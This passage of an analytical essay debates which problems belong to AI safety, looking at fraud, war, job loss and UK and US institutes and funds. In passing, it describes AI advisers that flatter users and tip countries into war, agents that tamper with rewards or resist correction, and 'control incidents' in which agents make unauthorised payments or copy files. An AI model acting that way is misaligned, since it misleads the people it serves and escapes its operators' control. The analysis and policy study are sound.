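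In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. They say that restricting access to the most advanced systems may help in the short run, but openly available models are only months behind. They still prefer to strengthen defences, though they admit the US government has a poor record of doing so. If hospitals need three years to repair their systems, a delay of a few months helps but still leaves them exposed for most of that time. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests that some of their policy conclusions may be right for nearly the opposite reason. If attackers' abilities are growing unusually fast, it is especially important not to slow down the defenders.

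### Seven cases

The table applies the four limits to seven problems. The entries are rough judgements, and several could change with better evidence.

| Problem | Harm AI adds | Design gap | Is knowledge of AI needed? | AI design compared with other means | Place in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system pursuing unintended goals | All of it | Large | Yes | Better, though outside defences help | Inside |
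| Engineered pandemics | Uncertain, possibly very large | Uncertain | For testing and restricting models | Probably worse than screening and vaccines | AI's contribution inside, general biosecurity outside |
| Online fraud | Probably large | Moderate | For model safeguards, less for filters | Probably worse than filters and bank checks | AI's contribution inside, ordinary fraud prevention outside |
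| War through failed bargaining | Uncertain | Unknown, possibly large | For AI advisers and negotiators | Unproven | Partly inside |
| Job loss | Disputed, possibly very large | Probably small | Mainly for forecasting | Probably worse than taxes and income support | Mostly outside |
| Data-centre water use | All water used for AI, with harm varying by place | Modest | For leaner models, not for cooling | Probably worse than better sites and cooling | Mostly outside |
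| Asteroid impact | None | None | No | Worse | Outside |

The definitions of AI safety agree on the top and bottom rows of the table, except that a definition limited to catastrophes would exclude minor cases of unintended goals. They disagree on most of the other rows.

Definitions of AI safety differ on whether to include fraud, partly because some exclude deliberate harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm where nobody is attacking or misusing the system, and leaves fraud to the separate field of AI security. A definition limited to accidents also excludes fraud. The Safety Conception includes AI's part in fraud. Dai's definition of AI risk excludes ordinary fraud because it doesn't threaten humanity's future, but could include an engineered pandemic if AI helped cause it and it was severe enough.

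Water use divides them differently, because the harm comes from running AI rather than from anything it produces. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, broadly defines safety as the absence of harm to people or the environment "resulting from a system's outcomes". It is unclear whether a data centre's use of cooling water counts as such an outcome. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explicitly count the energy used to train and run models as an environmental harm, and say that safety evaluations might cover environmental harm during training.

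Under the rule above, research on models that need less computing power could count as AI safety research where water is so scarce that data centres do great harm by using it. But companies already want cheaper models, so almost any gain in efficiency could then pass as safety research. Deciding where to build a data centre, or how to cool it with less water, requires knowledge of rivers and buildings, so it belongs to other fields.

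### War through failed bargaining

Suppose two countries, North and South, dispute territory worth 100. North has a 60% chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 15. North can expect 60 − 15 = 45 from fighting and South can expect 40 − 15 = 25. Any division that gives North between 45 and 75 is better for both than war.

Now suppose each government asks an AI adviser about its chance of victory, and each adviser flatters its user by adding 20 percentage points. North expects 80 − 15 = 65 from war and South expects 60 − 15 = 45. They now need 110 between them to prefer peace, but the territory is worth only 100. No division satisfies both, so the AI advice causes a war between countries that could otherwise have reached a settlement.

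Generals can make the same mistake without AI. If each side's generals overestimate its chances by 20 percentage points, the war happens anyway. AI doesn't cause that war, but an AI adviser whose confidence matched the evidence might prevent it. Making AI advisers better calibrated is the same work whether the overconfidence would have come from the AI or the generals, so a researcher can't know which kind of war she will be preventing. This is the best reason to include research on how AI advisers behave in disputes, even under a definition that covers only harm from AI.

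The reason doesn't apply to everything that might prevent a war. Bargaining can fail even when both advisers are honest. North may hide a new weapon because revealing it would let South prepare for it. South may expect to be much weaker in five years and doubt that North will keep its promises then. A calibrated adviser won't solve either problem, and leaders may prefer one that tells them they will win. An AI system that could verify promises might solve them, but human inspectors might do this better, and governments would have to trust the system enough to give it access.

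Experiments on group agreement have so far tested AI mediators only on people with little at stake. There is not yet enough evidence that an AI mediator for wars would do better than the alternatives, so a project to build one falls outside the limit for problems that AI didn't cause. A project to find out whether one could work has a better claim to count as AI safety research, just as measuring an asteroid's path is part of asteroid defence.

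Narayanan and Kapoor offer little help with this case because they exclude military AI from their analysis, which they say involves classified abilities and needs deeper study. They argue that countries have no straightforward reason to race towards careless use of civilian AI, since the accidents would mostly happen at home, as with nuclear power, but they accept that there was a race to build nuclear weapons.

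### Job loss

AI may cause most of the harm from job loss, but AI design can do little about it. Narayanan and Kapoor list massive job losses in particular occupations among large social risks, along with inequality and mass surveillance, and think these risks matter far more than catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology. *AI Could Break Things* suggests that the end of employment might be one of the few truly new problems AI could create. People displaced by earlier machines could look for other jobs, but there would be none left if machines could do everything.

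Building AI that helps workers instead of replacing them does not necessarily prevent job losses. Suppose a firm has ten translators who each translate 100 pages a week, and its customers want 1,000 pages a week. If AI translates half the pages on its own, the firm needs only five translators. If AI instead doubles what each translator can do, the firm still needs only five, unless lower prices lead customers to order more. The two designs feel very different to the people who keep their jobs, but the number of jobs depends on demand. In other occupations the design may matter more, for example if a tool lets nurses do work that only doctors could do before.

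*AI Could Break Things* proposes a universal basic income, a dividend from automation, and collective ownership of some resources. Choosing among these remedies requires economics and politics. Knowledge of AI helps mainly with predicting which jobs are at risk and when. A project that makes such predictions can reasonably count as AI safety. So can research on whether people could lose control of their institutions once nobody needs their work, the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

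Harding and Kirk-Giannini include economic harm in AI safety, so they would probably admit more than this. But they also say that AI safety researchers generally assume that an outcome is harmful and that they can measure it, and that work questioning either assumption often falls outside the field. Much of the argument about job loss is about whether it is harmful. A person who loses a tedious job but keeps the income may be better off, so the harm depends partly on how a society shares its wealth. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also place such questions of justice and power outside the field.

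Leaving most of this work to economists and labour ministries doesn't make it less urgent or excuse AI companies. A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws about present harms such as worker displacement and environmental damage. Someone who agrees with them about email filters can still support taxing automation or limiting data centres' water use.

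### How problems enter and leave the field

A problem can enter AI safety because people start using AI in a way that few expected. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI companions and "AI psychosis", one of the harmful effects of flattering chatbots, surprised most observers. Loneliness and delusions existed long before chatbots, but once many lonely or deluded people were confiding in AI, its design could ease their troubles or make them worse.

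A problem can also become part of AI safety when a better design becomes feasible, even if the harm hasn't changed. Twenty years ago, nobody could have built an assistant that discussed a worrying lump sensibly, so the lack of one wasn't an AI safety problem.

A problem can stop belonging to AI safety because of a defence that has nothing to do with AI. If telephone networks stopped criminals from faking a caller's number, AI could no longer add much to frauds that depend on a fake number, however well it imitated a bank clerk. Better evidence can also remove a problem from the field, for instance if larger trials with newer models found that AI gave no practical help to would-be bioterrorists. But a new model could reverse that finding within months, so researchers should decide which problems belong by the harm they expect over several years, to avoid redrawing the field with every release.

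A problem shouldn't stop counting as part of AI safety just because developers have it under control. Airliners rarely crash, partly because engineers keep working on aviation safety. Similarly, a model that no longer flatters its users may start doing so again after the next round of training.

Over time, added harm may become impossible to estimate. Nobody asks how many burglaries electricity causes, because a modern city without electricity is too hard to imagine. If AI becomes as common, nobody will be able to give a believable estimate of how much fraud or unemployment would exist without it. Researchers could still compare one way of building AI with another, so the design gap would become the more useful measure.

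## What the boundary changes in research, funding and government

A definition of AI safety has effects only when somebody acts on it, for example by rejecting a paper, refusing a grant or dropping a test. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect these effects to be stronger once journals, conferences, funders and university departments adopt the same boundary. They base this on sociologists' work on academic disciplines in general and did not measure the effects in AI safety. Shah's impression that papers on human safety were harder to publish fits their account, but it comes from one researcher. The evidence about what government institutes test is much better than the evidence about what researchers choose to read.

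### What researchers publish

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the topics covered in AI safety research, most of it peer-reviewed. They worried that people had come to equate the field with preventing extinction. They thought this could exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public, and turn people who doubt the extinction scenarios against safety measures in general.

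Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of academic papers, Web of Science and Scopus, finishing on 1 November 2023. They looked for papers whose title, abstract or keywords included a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with a stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". The search produced 2,666 papers. They found 117 more by tracing papers related to 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They kept 383 papers after discarding those that were not mainly about AI, were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI, or applied only to one very specific use.

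They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or corrupted images that a classifier gets wrong. The next largest was about systems that nobody can properly monitor, often because nobody understands their inner workings. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", covered agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and included some papers that discuss existential risk directly. Papers on systems whose goals differ from people's preferences formed a separate, mid-sized group, so the small size of the "undesirable behaviour" group doesn't mean that alignment work was rare. The most common kind of work was developing and testing an algorithm. About a tenth of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments.

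Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that the literature is too varied to support the idea that AI safety is mainly about extinction. This holds for the papers they counted, but the result depends heavily on their search terms. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, and someone who writes about sorting noisy data may never have thought of it as AI safety. The requirement about motives would have removed some of these papers, but the reviewers still had to judge which motives counted. A search for papers that call themselves AI safety research would have found fewer, and probably a larger share on advanced systems. A count of the field's papers can't settle the dispute over definitions, because whoever does the counting must first define the field.

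The review also doesn't show how much research there is on problems that AI worsens or could reduce. The third exclusion might remove a paper on detecting AI-written scams as too specific, and a paper on AI mediators might use none of the three safety words. The search also left out online forums, where Dai and Ngo made their arguments, and most papers that had not been peer reviewed. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both gaps and warn that the review describes the field only as it was in late 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

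They suggest that a broader understanding of the field would bring in more people and could lead to more funding. This is plausible, but a count of papers can't test it or show which papers influenced anyone. For example, a minister may have read ten pages about extinction and none of the papers on noisy data.

### Whether warnings about extinction distract people

Critics of the catastrophic definition often complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with members of the public between February and June 2024. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before they collected the data. The first experiment had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the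 United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's present harms, a third group read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be consistent across topics. Participants then rated, among other things, how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter.

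The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower people's ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms, and in the first experiment those ratings rose by 0.18 points. Participants in the third experiment thought present harms were considerably more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

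One result in the second experiment went the other way. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and some would look confirmed by chance. After they adjusted for this, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). They repeated the question in the third experiment and found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42.

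The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but they didn't measure the effect of years of such headlines. The participants were also paid volunteers on a survey website, and Hoes and Gilardi came to think that their first question about AI's capability didn't separate how likely a harm was from how much it would matter.

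A more important limit is that people can rate one concern higher without rating another lower, for example by raising extinction from 5 to 7 and leaving bias at 8. But if an institute moves 20 of its 100 researchers from bias to extinction, it has 20 fewer working on bias. The experiments tested individuals, though the complaint about distraction is often about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, draws the same distinction. It contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

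People who worry about a broader field fear that attention to bias and fraud will crowd out attention to extinction. Hoes and Gilardi had a group that read only about present harms, which could help test this, but their article focuses on the opposite concern, that attention to extinction crowds out attention to present harms.

### What the British institute dropped and kept

The effects of a boundary are easier to see in government, because governments have had to write down which harms their institutes will study. The United Kingdom set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its original mission, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. This mission limits the institute to fast-moving AI but doesn't limit the kinds of harm it can study.

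On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported criticism from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI's social effects.

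Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. These statements are consistent with dropping bias only if the institute had done little work on it. That may be true, since Alondra Nelson had complained a year earlier that the British institute was narrowing safety to technical issues with future systems. If so, the announcement ended less research than the headlines suggested, but still made it harder for the institute to take up bias later.

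Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems. A narrow definition of safety depends on other programmes covering what it leaves out. But Kyle gave no budgets for these programmes, and he didn't say whether their researchers can examine models before release, as the institute's can. If they can't, research on bias has lost that access by being outside the institute.

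The institute took on new subjects at about the same time. It gained a team on criminal misuse, and the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists "societal resilience" as a new activity for 2025. This covers overreliance on AI, unstable markets caused by interacting AI agents, and threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market. Another team studies how AI can manipulate people and how users can form one-sided emotional bonds with it. The remit became narrower in one direction and wider in another, and the new name describes it poorly because few people would call all of these subjects security.

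According to its agenda, the institute chooses among risks by considering whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI "particularly" exacerbates it, and whether a government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver the solution. The second consideration is close to the test of added harm, so the institute covers problems that AI worsens if they are serious enough. The third applies the idea of comparative advantage to institutions.

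The institute also tries to use a sensible baseline. Its criminal misuse team looks for help beyond what a criminal could already get from the internet, and its cyber team plans to compare unskilled people who have AI models with others who have only the internet. Its tests have not always met this standard. In one, researchers sent models a large set of requests for help with crime, such as how to embezzle from an employer without being caught, and a language model graded whether each reply gave substantial help. This measures how often a model complies, but not how much more it helps a criminal than a search engine would. The institute accepts that these tests cover only compliance and use only single written requests, and it plans to extend them.

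The AI Security Institute's criteria don't include a problem merely because better AI could reduce it, but its research can still address such problems indirectly. Its team on human influence plans to study whether people who ask AI for advice on their health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off, which could reveal benefits as well as harms. In April 2026 the institute published work on reducing sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users. A model that flatters less would help with people's weakness for flattery, which existed long before AI, even if the institute studied sycophancy for another reason.

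Whether this remit covers a harm matters because the institute gives AI companies its findings about requests their models should have refused. OpenAI and Anthropic have also cited AgentHarm, a set of tests the institute published for whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks. A researcher who finds that a model gives worse career advice to women can still publish a paper, but she can't reach the people who train the model through the institute.

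The emphasis on security may also limit what other researchers can read. The institute says it can't publish all of its methods and aims because the work is sensitive, and its public agenda omits the details of its research on dangerous science. The new name probably didn't cause this, since research on biological weapons would be sensitive under any name. But a field defined by such dangers will have more results that its researchers can't share.

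### The American centre

The first US AI Safety Institute had a broader remit. Albergotti reported in 2024 that it covered everything from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. In 2025 the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, so the latest name doesn't mean that the centre now studies only superintelligent machines.

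The centre's guidance is more informative than its names. On 16 October 2026 its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train or test AI agents. The centre wrote them with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices introduce the term "control incident" for when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. Examples include making unauthorised payments and contacting outsiders without permission.

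"Uninstructed" excludes anything that an attacker told the agent to do. An agent that copies confidential files to an outside server on its own initiative has caused a control incident, but the agencies treat the same action as instructed if the agent was obeying a command that a hacker had hidden in a web page. Amodei and colleagues drew much the same line between accidents and abuse in 2016, and it now affects what companies are asked to report. In practice, an engineer who finds the copied files may not know for days which of the two happened. The guidance reduces this problem by including near misses and by stating that control incidents and ordinary security breaches can overlap.

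The guidance is therefore about problems that AI causes. The centre also works on some problems that AI worsens, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, but neither the guidance nor the reports about the centre suggest that it takes on problems just because AI might reduce them.

In practice, the US centre's remit may matter less than how well it is staffed, funded and led. In November 2026 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of the same Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government had hired a director in April but dismissed that person within days, and the next director resigned after a few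 months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics feared officials would alter or suppress findings to please technology companies, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

None of this follows from a definition of AI safety. Even with a perfect definition, a centre would protect nobody from a danger it found but told no one about.

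### Whom governments listen to

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's strongest practical claim was that the field's boundary affects which experts politicians hear. In Britain, for example, Kyle's letter cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review of research on advanced AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He argued that the renamed institute should look beyond present-day security threats, partly because the report warned that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. So a review by scientists helped a minister justify keeping loss of control within the institute's remit. The misuse he mentioned includes problems that AI worsens, but he did not cite the review on problems that AI might reduce.

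The review and the institute are not independent sources of advice. The AI Security Institute coordinated an earlier edition of the review, and its *About* page lists Bengio as a member of its advisory board. The same page says that the institute's interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and that its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records that one of the institute's leaders also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September 2026. The institute's remit and its staff probably influence each other. A remit about advanced AI and security leads an institute to hire people with these backgrounds, and they then help decide the next remit.

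Their advice reaches the prime minister, Andy Burnham. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee about a letter in which the institute warned that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it said it was highly uncertain about this. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham had spoken two days earlier to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and planned to speak to the head of OpenAI.

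A news story about one week of meetings doesn't show that the narrow remit kept other experts out of them. It doesn't list everyone a prime minister consults, and he might have called the same three people whatever the institute studied. Showing that the boundary made a difference would require comparing similar governments whose institutes had different remits, or checking whether a government consulted different people after its institute's remit changed.

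### What funders pay for

Funding rules draw the boundary more sharply, because an applicant either qualifies or doesn't. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced grants of up to £200,000 for researchers anywhere in the world to work on protecting critical industries, preventing the misuse of AI, or keeping very capable systems under human oversight and control. Research on misuse includes problems that AI worsens. Research on protecting critical industries could also cover some problems that AI did not cause, since a power grid that can withstand an AI-assisted attack can probably withstand many ordinary ones too.

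The Alignment Project has a narrower purpose. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced the first 60 projects and said that new partners had brought the total funding to £27 million. A researcher who wants models to state their confidence accurately could plausibly apply, but one who wants to build an AI mediator for trade unions and employers would have to explain how it relates to alignment.

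The government was much less strict in its autumn 2026 Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four items under "AI Security":

- £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats
- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure
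- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", of which £25 million is a fund for companies and researchers working on AI and cybersecurity

The largest item mainly funds the use of AI against disease, or work that may not involve AI at all, such as the £65 million for better monitoring and for medicines against priority pathogens. By the rule suggested earlier, most of this is general biosecurity, and only work on AI's own contribution to the danger counts as AI safety. The government evidently found it natural to group the two together. An outbreak detector is useful whether a disease came from an AI-assisted attack or from an animal.

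The government did not treat every use of AI against an old problem as a security matter. *Budget Bytes*, a summary of the package by the technology industry's trade association, techUK, lists a £15 million AI prize for healthcare and £23 million for an AI Economics Institute under economic growth. The Treasury separately promises £10 million a year for understanding how AI will change jobs, which may overlap with the institute's funding. So the government classed pandemics as security but left ordinary illness and job loss to other programmes. The division seems to depend on whether a problem looks like a threat to the nation, and has little to do with whether AI caused it.

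| Institution or fund | Published sum | Problems AI worsens | Problems AI could reduce but did not cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year before the extra £120 million | Yes, if severe | Only indirectly |
| US centre (CAISSI) | $10 million a year | Some | No sign of it |
| Challenge Fund | Up to £200,000 per grant | Yes | Some, through protecting critical industries |
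| Alignment Project | £27 million | Only through alignment | Only through alignment |
| UK biosecurity initiative | £165 million | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber Shield innovation fund | £25 million | Yes | Yes, for ordinary cyberattacks |

OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models. This could influence which defences it tries, because credits can pay for a model to search hospital records for an unusual illness but not for better ventilation. If funders count old problems as AI safety because AI might help solve them, AI companies have an obvious reason to encourage this, and remedies that involve AI may get more support than they deserve.

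### Whether a wider remit takes resources from alignment

People who want a narrow field fear that every new subject will take money or researchers from alignment. This could happen, but alignment's share of a field can also shrink without it losing either. Suppose an institute has 100 researchers, 30 of whom work on alignment. It expands its remit to include fraud and job loss, and hires 40 people to study them. Alignment's share of the staff falls from 30% to 21%, but the same 30 people still work on it. Alignment has lost out only if the institute would otherwise have spent some of the new money on it, which depends on why the institute received the money. A finance minister who is worried about fraud might have given nothing to an institute that didn't study it.

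The published British figures don't show money moving away from alignment. After the institute took on criminal misuse and societal resilience, it still listed alignment and control among its research areas, and the Alignment Project began paying outside researchers. The £165 million for biosecurity was announced together with an increase for the institute. But the institute gives only one total for all its work, £66 million a year, so outsiders couldn't see a shift between teams. The Treasury's figures also don't show whether it considered giving the institute more and the biosecurity laboratory less.

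A broader boundary can also move researchers, whose time is harder to replace than a grant. In one documented case mentioned by Albergotti, nine-tenths of Google's Responsible Innovation Team, which worked on AI ethics, joined the trust and safety staff. He gives it as an example of how "safety" was absorbing other subjects. The case shows a broader label changing who works with whom, but it took no one from alignment because the people who moved came from ethics. The number who moved doesn't show whether their work on ethics or on trust and safety improved.
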